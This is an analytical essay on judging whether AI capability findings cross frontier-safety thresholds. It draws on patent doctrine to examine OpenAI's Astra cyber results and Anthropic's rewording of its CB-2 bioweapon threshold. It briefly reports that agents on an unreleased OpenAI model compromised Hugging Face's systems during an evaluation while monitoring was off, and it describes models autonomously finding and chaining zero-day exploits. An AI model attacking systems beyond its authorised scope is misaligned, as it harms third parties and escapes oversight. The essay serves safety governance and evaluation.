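# Deciding when two AI capability findings count as the same hazard

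## What is being compared, and what the answer decides

AI companies test their models for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many have published policies on how much ability requires stronger protection. To apply such a policy, someone has to decide whether the ability a test found is the one the policy describes, and the wording seldom matches. Results come as scores, expert write-ups or accounts of an incident, while each company's policy uses its own general terms. Patent courts have worked on a similar problem since the nineteenth century, because they often have to decide whether two differently worded descriptions cover the same invention.

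In September 2026, OpenAI published two results that show the difficulty. Both concern Astra, a model it was then preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened an HTML file.

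These findings are one hazard if sorted by topic, since both are about writing exploits, but two if sorted by the harm that could follow. A known vulnerability usually has a patch, so skill at exploiting it mainly endangers people who haven't installed the patch. A vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, called a zero-day, has no patch, so keeping software up to date doesn't protect against it. The name of a test doesn't settle which hazard its results concern, because a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities can produce evidence of the greater ability to find and exploit zero-days. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench problems in training, so it built a second set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These were also known vulnerabilities, but while working on them Astra discovered two zero-days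 and used them in its attack.

### Findings, hazards and thresholds

Each of these results is a capability finding, meaning a reported result about what a model, or a technique used with it, can do. Capability findings include test scores, discovered weaknesses and the reports of red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults). A hazard is a way in which a capability could lead to serious harm. To specify a hazard, an analyst has to say who acts, by what steps and with what result. The steps from the model's help to the harmful outcome are the risk pathway. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how companies arrive at these pathways. Analysts may start from a catastrophe and work back to what AI would contribute, or start from a model's abilities and work forward to possible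 misuse.

Findings and hazards do not correspond one to one. OpenAI names two pathways to harm from Astra's skill at attacking computers. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. The evidence of skill is the same for both, but they are separate hazards because the actor differs.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a company or law requires more safeguards or a decision. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as access limits, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Crossing a threshold does not by itself forbid release. The Frontier Model Forum separates thresholds for capability from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which apply after a company has added its safeguards. Astra crossed a capability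 threshold but met the threshold for deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company classed Astra at its highest level of cyber capability and released it on 3 September with stronger protections.

Uplift is how much a model raises an actor's chance of success. If a group had a 2% chance of completing some attack without a model and a 10% chance with one, the uplift would be eight percentage points, though real estimates are rarely so exact. The baseline also needs a date, because the other tools available to the actor change over time. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, according to quotations in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A model could therefore cross that threshold while adding little to what people can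 already get from competing models.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, including the tools, prompts and computing budget they give it. Two teams can report different findings about the same model simply because one tried harder. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Access also affects findings. OpenAI's published Astra scores come from a configuration with special access for defensive security work, while ordinary users get a more restricted one.

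### The company frameworks and the laws that refer to them

METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. Anthropic issued the earliest in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, and it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, which was still the latest on the company's *Frontier Safety* page as of July. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each meant to be the minimum set of capabilities a model would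 need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant risks that may appear sooner.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less settled. Version 2, of April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) dates most of the framework's contents to December 2023. OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra in September, and it does not appear to have published a replacement framework since.

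In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, which makes it hard to say whether a finding matches a threshold. The scores rate the documents, not the companies' conduct, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since.

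Legislators have nevertheless begun to build on company frameworks. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework and define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

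Some companies now keep separate documents for legal requirements and for their own safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories METR lists for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. One of a company's documents can therefore cover a finding that the other does not.

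### Three questions

"Is it the same?" can mean three different things here, and a different decision hangs on each.

*Does the finding fall under an existing threshold?* If it does, the developer's framework calls for safeguards. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. For Astra, the company delayed parts of the development and release and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A negative answer matters just as much, because a missed match can end the inquiry. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

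Whether a finding is new decides what a company has to report or analyse afresh. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days after determining that certain risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before. These rules compare models to decide what must be reported, so the questions of novelty and danger overlap in practice, but they can have different answers. If another company's model built the same kind of browser attack next month, the finding would hardly be new, but the attack would be just as dangerous.

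*Is this model no more dangerous than one already assessed?* This question compares a whole model with one already assessed, called the reference model, and release depends on the answer. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group and justify the grouping, and the EU's Code also has a comparison rule. The method depends heavily on the reference model. A new model may be no worse than its predecessor because the predecessor was already dangerous. And if each new model has only to add little to the risk that other models already pose, the small additions can accumulate, which the Frontier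 Model Forum calls "risk creep".

### Two ways to be wrong

A company that treats two hazards as one may believe that safeguards against the first also cover the second. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring high-risk accounts make it harder for a criminal to use the model, but neither does much about a model that attacks a system nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI had encountered that problem before it released Astra. During a cyber evaluation, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's mistake was more about how capable the model was than about which hazard it posed, but it left the kind of gap that treating two different hazards as one would leave.

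The opposite error is to treat one hazard as two. This wastes effort, since two teams assess the same danger and design the same safeguards. It also leads to double counting. Astra's ExploitBench score, its results on the newer V8 vulnerabilities and its browser attack rest to some extent on one skill, so counting them as three separate dangers would overstate the total. In the worst case, people fail to apply a threshold to a capability because it has a new label. Suppose a threshold refers to zero-day exploits, and a company describes its model as producing "automated proof of vulnerability" for software maintainers. If the output is working attack code for unknown flaws, the threshold was meant to cover it, but a reader who went by labels would miss that.

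The more cautious answer depends on the decision. If the question is whether a finding crosses a threshold, "same" is more cautious because safeguards follow. If the question is whether a finding is already known, or whether an earlier assessment clears a new model, "different" is more cautious because "same" ends the review. An assessor who habitually defines hazards broadly will tend to answer "same" in both situations, and so will be careful about safeguards but not about releasing models.

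### What patent law has to offer

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Its claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Lawyers divide each claim into elements, which are its separate requirements. A claim to a folding stool might have three: a seat, three legs, and a joint that lets the legs fold. Someone who makes a stool with all three infringes the claim. Lawyers use the same list to test whether the invention is new. If a single earlier publication disclosed a stool with all three elements, the claim is invalid. Both tests compare a product or an earlier disclosure with the text of the claim, rather than one product with another, so patent law offers less help in deciding whether one AI model can stand in for another.

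Thresholds also have separate elements. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them without human intervention, at every level of severity and in many well-defended critical systems in real use. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score does not meet this condition because the vulnerabilities were already known. The browser attack does satisfy the requirement that the flaws be unknown. Experts also watched Astra chain several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation.

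Under a literal reading, a patent claim covers only what its words describe. Courts learned early that copyists could get round this. In *Winans v. Denmead*, a US Supreme Court case from 1854, an inventor had claimed a coal wagon whose body was shaped like a cone with the tip cut off, so that the load pressed evenly on the sides. A rival built an octagonal body that worked in much the same way but fell outside the claim's literal words because it wasn't circular. The Court voted five to four to send the case back for a new trial, reasoning that a patent would protect very little if a change of shape were enough to escape it. Later courts developed this reasoning into tests of equivalence, which extend a claim to things that differ only insubstantially from its words.

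Wording can also be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that would compress two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

Nobody appears to have published an application of patent tests to AI thresholds, so any argument for using them there rests on analogy. The tests may not carry over, because patents are meant to reward inventors and thresholds are meant to limit danger. The drafters may also have opposite incentives. An inventor drafts the patent claims and gains from making them broad, so if a court insists on their narrow wording, the inventor bears the loss from poor drafting. A company drafts its own thresholds and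 may gain from making them narrow. If a regulator insists on the narrow wording, the company is relieved of a duty and the public carries the risk.

Patent law also has to leave competitors free to build whatever a claim does not cover, and much of the case for reading claims literally is that competitors need to know what is covered. That argument partly applies to AI developers, who need to know in advance which results will oblige them to act. But a patent court can usually examine the finished product, while whoever applies a capability threshold has to judge harm that has not happened yet, from tests that may have missed some of what the model can do.

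## Reading a threshold's words against its purpose

In a US patent case, the judge decides what the words of a claim mean before anyone compares them with the product. Otherwise, someone who already has an answer in mind could stretch the words to fit the product. People applying an AI threshold may be tempted to do the same. It is safer to write down what each element of the threshold requires, and what the threshold as a whole is for, before looking at test results. This can be awkward. For three months in 2026, the published wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) was broader than the company's own reading of it.

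### How the CB-2 wording changed

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon, while CB-2 concerns new kinds. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, a model met CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The policy's example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It gave no measure of how much help was significant and no baseline for comparison.

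The difficulty surfaced in April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, the company concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic conceded that the threshold's wording, taken "at face value", covered Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy focused on, and it expected to revise the wording. The paper at one point attributes the planned revision to CB-1, but between February and July the wording of CB-2 changed and that of CB-1 did not.

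Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the new text on 26 May. A model now meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The model's help would have to let a well-resourced team take the work all the way from designing an agent to spreading it, without the world-leading specialist, one of a small number, whom it would otherwise need to recruit. Footnotes give figures for some of these conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the text and the footnotes in July.

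| Element | February 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Significant help | Substitution for scarce specialists, of whom there might be hundreds | Narrower |
| Actor | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | More specific |
| Work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to dissemination | Narrower |
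| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Broader |
| Baseline | None given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | More specific |

Anthropic's public log of updates says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to follow the threat of concern more closely. Two days after the change took effect, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 called it "a clarification of the intent" and added that the company's past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. That is plausible. Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Those weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that a model can replace a leading scientist, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it can help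 one. Before May, the company seems to have been applying something close to the May threshold while publishing the February one.

The difference mattered in June, when Anthropic (2026) judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic's evidence suggested that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. The February wording described very nearly the same capability, so the main question left under it would have been whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19.

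Anthropic still responded to the finding by giving Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, filters that restrict advanced biological research. It planned to open the model's full biological abilities only to vetted users. Its policy lists similar measures for models that cross CB-2, extending the CB-1 protections to a wider set of uses. The rewording therefore seems to have affected the label more than the safeguards. Anthropic has since placed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well.

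### Inside the words, outside the principle

Patent law has a counterpart to what Anthropic did in April. Under the reverse doctrine of equivalents, a court may find that a product does not infringe a patent, even though it literally meets every element of a claim, because it works on a substantially different principle. The doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's 1898 decision in *Boyden Power-Brake v. Westinghouse*. George Westinghouse had patented a train brake that, in an emergency, sent air straight from the main pipe into the brake cylinders. Boyden's brake did the same with a different arrangement of valves. The Court reasoned that even if the claim's words described Boyden's device, he did not infringe if he had changed the principle so far that the words no longer represented what Westinghouse had invented. It compared him to someone who violates the letter of a statute but not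 its purpose.

Later courts recognized the exception but almost never applied it. In 2002 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, noted that it had never affirmed a finding of non-infringement on this ground. The exception also failed in *Steuben Foods v. Shibuya Hoppmann* (2025). A jury found that a bottling machine infringed a patent on filling containers under sterile conditions, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought the machine worked on a different principle. The Federal Circuit reversed his decision because the patent owner's expert had given the jury evidence that the principle was the same. The owner also argued that Congress had abolished the exception when it rewrote patent law in 1952. The court found that argument compelling but did not rule on it.

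Under the doctrine, the party asking to be excused is never the one who wrote the claim, and it must first show that the principle differs. The other side can then rebut that showing with evidence. Anthropic both writes its thresholds and decides whether to excuse itself from them, with no opposing party to rebut its case. By analogy, a company that wants to set aside a literal match with its own threshold should have to show at least as much as Boyden did, although no framework or law requires it.

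A company that relies on a threshold's purpose over its wording should first admit that the finding matches the wording, and name the words it proposes to disregard. Anthropic did admit the match for Opus 4.7, though its policy didn't require it to. The company should also be able to cite a statement of the threshold's purpose from before the finding, because a purpose written down afterwards can be fitted to the result. Anthropic's published history gives it little support here. According to its update log, Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. The February 2026 text referred to significant help. Both describe assistance, with no suggestion that a model has to replace a specialist.

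If "many models already" meet a threshold, its wording may be too broad or many models may be dangerous, and counting them doesn't show which. A better test would give some expert teams the model and others only older tools, then compare them on the steps where real projects fail. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, and it acknowledged uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons development by experts. That uncertainty was central under the February wording but hardly affects the result under the May wording.

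Whether help short of substitution can safely be ignored depends on how the steps of an attack combine. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. In the simplest form of their model, every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance of completing that stage, given success in the stages before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 30% chance at each of two routine stages, a 1% chance at the stage that needs a rare specialist, and a 50% chance of completing all the rest. Its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1 in 2,200. A model that raises both routine stages to 60% improves this to about 1 in 560. A model that substitutes for the specialist and raises that stage to 50% improves it to about 1 in 44. On these figures, the May wording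 picks out the model that increases the team's overall chance more.

The result changes if the team already has its specialist. Help with the two routine stages then raises its chance of success from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 11, which is a large increase in danger even though the help doesn't replace a specialist. The February wording gave an expert-backed team as its example of a threat actor, so it is hard to treat this case as an accident of loose drafting.

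The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar worry in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He finds substitution a reasonable main scenario but is uneasy about considering only that one. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects any frontier company to change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model is plainly risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will rationalise, and advance commitments exist to stop them. He accepts, however, that companies won't write strict rules if they can never relax them.

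### Thresholds that describe a result

CB-2 is also hard to apply because it defines an ability by what the ability achieves. Patent lawyers call this functional claiming, and it has caused trouble for decades. In *Halliburton v. Walker* (1946), the patent covered a device for finding the depth of liquid in an oil well. Earlier devices sent a sound down the well and recorded the echo. Walker added a tuned pipe that picked out the echoes from the joints in the well's tubing, so that an operator could count them to work out the distance. His claims described this part only as a means of picking out those echoes. Halliburton did the same job with an electrical filter. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid because they described the new part of the invention only by what it did, which left other inventors unable to tell which devices they were free to build.

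Congress partly reversed that decision in 1952. An inventor may now claim a "means for" doing something, but the claim covers only the means the patent describes and their equivalents.

*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a particular part of a protein and blocking its effect. Amgen had identified 26 by their chemical sequences but claimed every antibody that did the same two things, possibly millions. The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid because a patent must enable skilled readers to make everything it claims, and Amgen had left them to find most of the antibodies by trial and error.

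Part of the courts' complaint doesn't apply to thresholds. A patent should not reward people for things they didn't invent, but a threshold should cover routes to harm that nobody has thought of yet. If a threshold listed specific laboratory techniques, it would miss the first model to find a different one. So functional wording is probably right for thresholds like CB-2.

The complaint about uncertainty does apply here. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The decision therefore depends on whatever tests the company runs for each model, and these cover only a small part of the function. Two of the automated tests for Opus 4.8 were relevant to CB-2. In one, the model designed RNA sequences and predicted how well they would work. In the other, it predicted which altered virus shells would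 still package their genetic contents. Anthropic treats success on either as an early indicator, necessary for the wider ability but not sufficient. Neither test covers formulation or dissemination, which the threshold includes. Amgen's 26 antibodies were not enough to support its claim to the whole class, and an assessor who passes a model on the basis of a few narrow tests makes a comparable leap.

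The compromise of 1952 suggests a partial remedy. A company could keep the functional wording and add examples of findings that would and would not meet it, while stating that close equivalents also count. Anthropic's May footnotes do a little of this by describing the team and the baseline. Its threshold for automated research is more specific. One way for models to meet it is to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. In biology, some examples would be dangerous to publish, so the assessors might have to keep part of the list private.

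### When the drafter changes the words

Patent applicants often narrow their claims to get them past an examiner. Their written exchange with the examiner is called the prosecution history. Under prosecution history estoppel, a patent owner cannot later use equivalence to recover what it gave up to obtain the patent.

The leading case is *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2002). Festo's patents covered a device that used magnets to move objects. During proceedings at the Patent Office, Festo amended its claims to require a pair of sealing rings and an outer sleeve made of magnetisable material. A competitor then sold a device with one sealing ring and a sleeve of non-magnetisable aluminium alloy. That device fell outside the wording of the claims, so Festo argued that it was equivalent to the patented one.

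The Supreme Court set out how to deal with such a case. The judge asks whether the amendment narrowed the claim, and whether the applicant made it to satisfy a legal requirement for a patent. If the record gives no reason, the judge presumes that it was one of those requirements, as the Court had held in *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997). Once both points are established, the judge presumes that the owner surrendered everything between the old wording and the new. The owner can rebut this for a particular substitute by proving any one of three things:

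- Nobody could have foreseen the substitute at the time.
- The reason for the amendment was no more than tangentially related to the substitute.
- For some other reason, the owner could not reasonably have been expected to describe the substitute.

The Federal Circuit had wanted to bar all equivalence for any element narrowed in this way, but the Supreme Court rejected that as too rigid. Festo still lost in 2007 because an aluminium sleeve had been foreseeable.

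A related rule applies to what a patent drafter describes but doesn't claim. The patent in *Johnson & Johnston v. R.E. Service* (2002) covered a way of protecting thin copper foil while making circuit boards by attaching it to an aluminium sheet. The description mentioned that steel would also work, but the claims named only aluminium. When a competitor used steel, the Federal Circuit held that the patent owner had given the steel version to the public.

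Applied unchanged to AI thresholds, both rules would excuse companies from safeguards. A patent owner loses by surrendering territory, but a company that does so has fewer findings that call for safeguards. A company would also benefit from describing a hazard and leaving it out of its thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy discussed sophisticated cyberattacks but set no threshold for them, and version 3.0 dropped the category. In April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and this triggered nothing in the policy. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and restricts access to them. In the patent case, the owner's description of steel left competitors free to use it, but a company's description of a hazard is better taken as evidence that it knew of the danger, and it needs a reason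 for leaving the hazard out.

The useful part of *Festo* is its presumption, which can be adapted to AI thresholds. When a company narrows a threshold, outsiders should presume that it has relaxed its commitment, and the company should have to prove otherwise or defend the relaxation. Calling the change a "clarification" would not be enough to rebut the presumption. Patent law has a test for whether new wording only clarifies the old. When the Patent Office reissues a patent with corrected wording, the owner can enforce it against past conduct only to the extent that the old and new claims are "substantially identical", which courts decide by comparing what each version covers.

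The two versions of CB-2 fail that test. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing any specialist can meet the February wording but not the May wording, and Mythos 5 comes close to being a real example. A model that replaces a specialist, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, meets only the May wording.

*Festo*'s exceptions would not help Anthropic much either. The company could hardly argue that nobody foresaw models giving significant help to expert teams, since within about two months of publishing the threshold it wrote that many models already did. The reason for the change was also not tangential, because the change was about what kind of help should count. Anthropic's best answer is that it announced its narrower reading in April, before it altered the text. That is evidence of candour, but it is weak evidence of what the company meant when it wrote the threshold,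 because a model had already met the threshold as worded.

A company that calls a change a clarification could therefore be asked either to keep applying the threshold to everything the old wording covered, or to acknowledge a revision and give reasons for it. If the meaning hasn't changed, the company loses nothing by doing the first. The choice could also matter legally, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, and Anthropic uses the same CB-2 definition in the separate framework it keeps for compliance.

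Anthropic left a better record in version 3.4 of the policy than it did for CB-2, because it named the kind of finding it was leaving out and explained why, even if one can disagree with the explanation. Discussion of the policy had raised the question of whether Anthropic would consider its automated research threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic answered in the changelog that it would not, because the trend might then just continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

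If correcting a threshold means being held to its old wording, companies will leave mistakes alone or write thresholds so vague that they never need correcting. Anthropic said in 2024 that it meant to clarify ambiguities in its policy proactively, and a good rule would not punish it for doing so. This is a reason to make the presumption rebuttable, as the Supreme Court did for patent owners in *Festo*.

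### Who gains from narrow words

The patent rules keep reversing when applied to thresholds because a patent applicant gains from broad words, while a company may gain from narrow ones. Patent law also restrains the applicant, since a broad claim is more likely to cover something already known, which makes it invalid, and an examiner will have resisted it from the start. No examiner pushes back when a company chooses narrow words that put off expensive safeguards and delays. Under Anthropic's policy, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and can also propose changes to it. The board approves changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

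The incentive to read a threshold narrowly is not always strong. GovAI notes that Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the current version, the company makes no such unconditional promise about the standards it recommends for the whole industry, so less depends on whether a model crosses a threshold. A company may also gain a reputation for care by writing broad thresholds. Still, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company chose a narrow reading because of better science or to meet a release date, and the reading should be defensible either way.

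Contract law is a closer guide here than patent law. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, especially in insurance policies, where the customer had no say in the wording. Applied to thresholds, this rule would treat a doubtful finding as a crossing until the company shows otherwise. Anthropic already does this at the lower threshold, CB-1. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had passed, and treated the model as if it had. At CB-2 in April, it resolved the conflict between the threshold's words and purpose by deciding against a crossing.

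Caution of this kind has drawbacks. The filters on Fable 5 can divert legitimate biologists to a weaker model, and a threshold that nearly every model meets no longer shows which ones need extra care. If Anthropic was right that the February wording caught many harmless models, it had good reason to change that wording. But the timing was poor, because the new wording took effect two days before the company published its results for Opus 4.8, when it must already have done most of the testing. A company that finds its threshold too broad can publish new wording with its reasons, apply the safeguards in the meantime, and start using the new wording with the next model whose results it has not yet seen.

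## Testing whether a differently described finding crosses the same threshold

Anthropic had trouble with CB-2 because a finding matched the threshold's wording but, in the company's view, not its purpose. Assessors will also face the reverse case, where a model does something the drafters didn't describe but that looks just as dangerous. Patent courts have written procedures for deciding when something outside the wording of a claim is close enough to be covered.

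### Function, way and result

The best-known test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). Linde owned a patent on a flux, a material used in electric welding. The patent's valid claims required silicates of alkaline earth metals, such as the calcium and magnesium in Linde's own flux. The rival product, Lincolnweld, used calcium and manganese, which is not an alkaline earth metal. The two fluxes were otherwise alike and produced the same kind and quality of weld.

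The Court began with the words of the claim. If a product falls outside them, the patent owner can still win by showing that it performs substantially the same function in much the same way and produces the same result. Chemists testified that manganese and magnesium react similarly in many respects, and a metallurgist said that they serve the same purpose in a flux. Two earlier patents had already described welding materials that contained manganese. The Court gave weight to such evidence because it helped show whether skilled people would have known that the two ingredients were interchangeable. It upheld the finding of infringement.

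The Court also warned that equivalence is "not the prisoner of a formula" and that it depends on an ingredient's purpose and how it behaves when combined with the other ingredients. The trial judge spent about three weeks on the case and visited laboratories to watch welding demonstrations. Someone who compares two AI findings from their written summaries has much less evidence.

Justice Black dissented, pointing out that the inventors had experimented with manganese silicate themselves and that the Court had already struck down broader claims that covered it. He thought an owner who had claimed too little should ask the Patent Office for a corrected patent, which would not apply retroactively to rivals. Part of this objection applies to thresholds, since a developer can't plan around one that expands to cover whatever an assessor finds alarming. A company could address this by using equivalence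 as a stopgap, applying the safeguards at once and then amending the threshold's wording so that the next developer doesn't have to guess.

In a threshold, the function is what the model does for the attacker, the result is what the attacker can then achieve, and the way is the technique. Function and result are usually easier to match than the technique. *Graver Tank* offers little guidance on how similar two techniques must be.

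### One element at a time

By the 1990s the Supreme Court was worried that judges and juries were using equivalence too freely. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), the patent covered purifying dye by filtering it through a membrane at a pH of "approximately 6.0 to 9.0". Warner-Jenkinson's process ran at 5.0. A jury found the two processes equivalent, although the company learned of the patent only after it began using its process commercially.

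Because pH is a logarithmic scale, a solution at 5.0 is ten times as acidic as one at 6.0. The practical effect of that difference depends on the process. Warner-Jenkinson argued that the patented process foamed below 6.0, while Hilton Davis replied that it had tested the process successfully down to 2.2. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether 5.0 was equivalent, partly because nobody had explained why the patent had a lower limit, and the explanation could matter for estoppel.

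The Court held that a judge or jury must take each element of the claim in turn and ask whether the product contains that element or an equivalent of it. Otherwise a close match on most elements could hide the absence of another. The Court found the function-way-result wording of the test suitable for machines but often a poor fit for other products and processes. It observed that the alternative, asking whether the differences are insubstantial, gives little guidance on what makes a difference insubstantial. It left the choice of wording to the facts of each case.

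The element-by-element rule is useful for thresholds with several conditions. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity can require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention". A model might do everything else in that condition but need an expert to choose which flaws to pursue. It would look like a near-perfect match in an overall comparison, but under the element-by-element rule it doesn't meet the requirement about human intervention, because the expert supplies a skill that an attacker would have to find. If the model only needed someone to restart it after a crash, the difference would be insubstantial.

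Assessors also need to ask whether a numerical difference changes the hazard. Suppose a model could replace Anthropic's research and engineering staff at six times the cost, just over the limit of about five times in the company's threshold for automated research. A company that could easily afford either cost would be in much the same position at six times as at five.

### What a skilled reader would conclude

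The UK Supreme Court adopted a different procedure in *Actavis v Eli Lilly* (2017). Eli Lilly had patented the use of a cancer drug, pemetrexed disodium, with vitamin B12, which largely prevents the drug's serious side effects. Actavis planned to sell three products that combined the vitamin with other chemical forms of pemetrexed. The lower courts found no direct infringement. The Supreme Court agreed that "pemetrexed disodium" could not mean any of the other forms, but held unanimously that all three products infringed.

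It reached that result by separating two issues that earlier British judges had run together. A court first interprets the claim in the normal way. If the product falls outside it, the court then asks whether the difference is immaterial, with three questions as a guide:

1. Does the variant produce essentially the same result as the invention's central idea, and in essentially the same way?
2. Would a skilled reader who knew that the variant achieved that result find it obvious that it did so in substantially the same way?
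3. Would such a reader have concluded that the patent owner nonetheless meant the literal wording to be essential?

The patent owner needs the answers to the three questions to be yes, yes and no. An older version of the second question asked whether a skilled reader could have worked out for themselves that the variant made no material difference. To predict which forms of pemetrexed would work, a chemist would have had to at least test how well they dissolved, although such testing was routine. The UK Supreme Court thought the older version too hard on patent owners, so the question now assumes the reader knows that the variant works.

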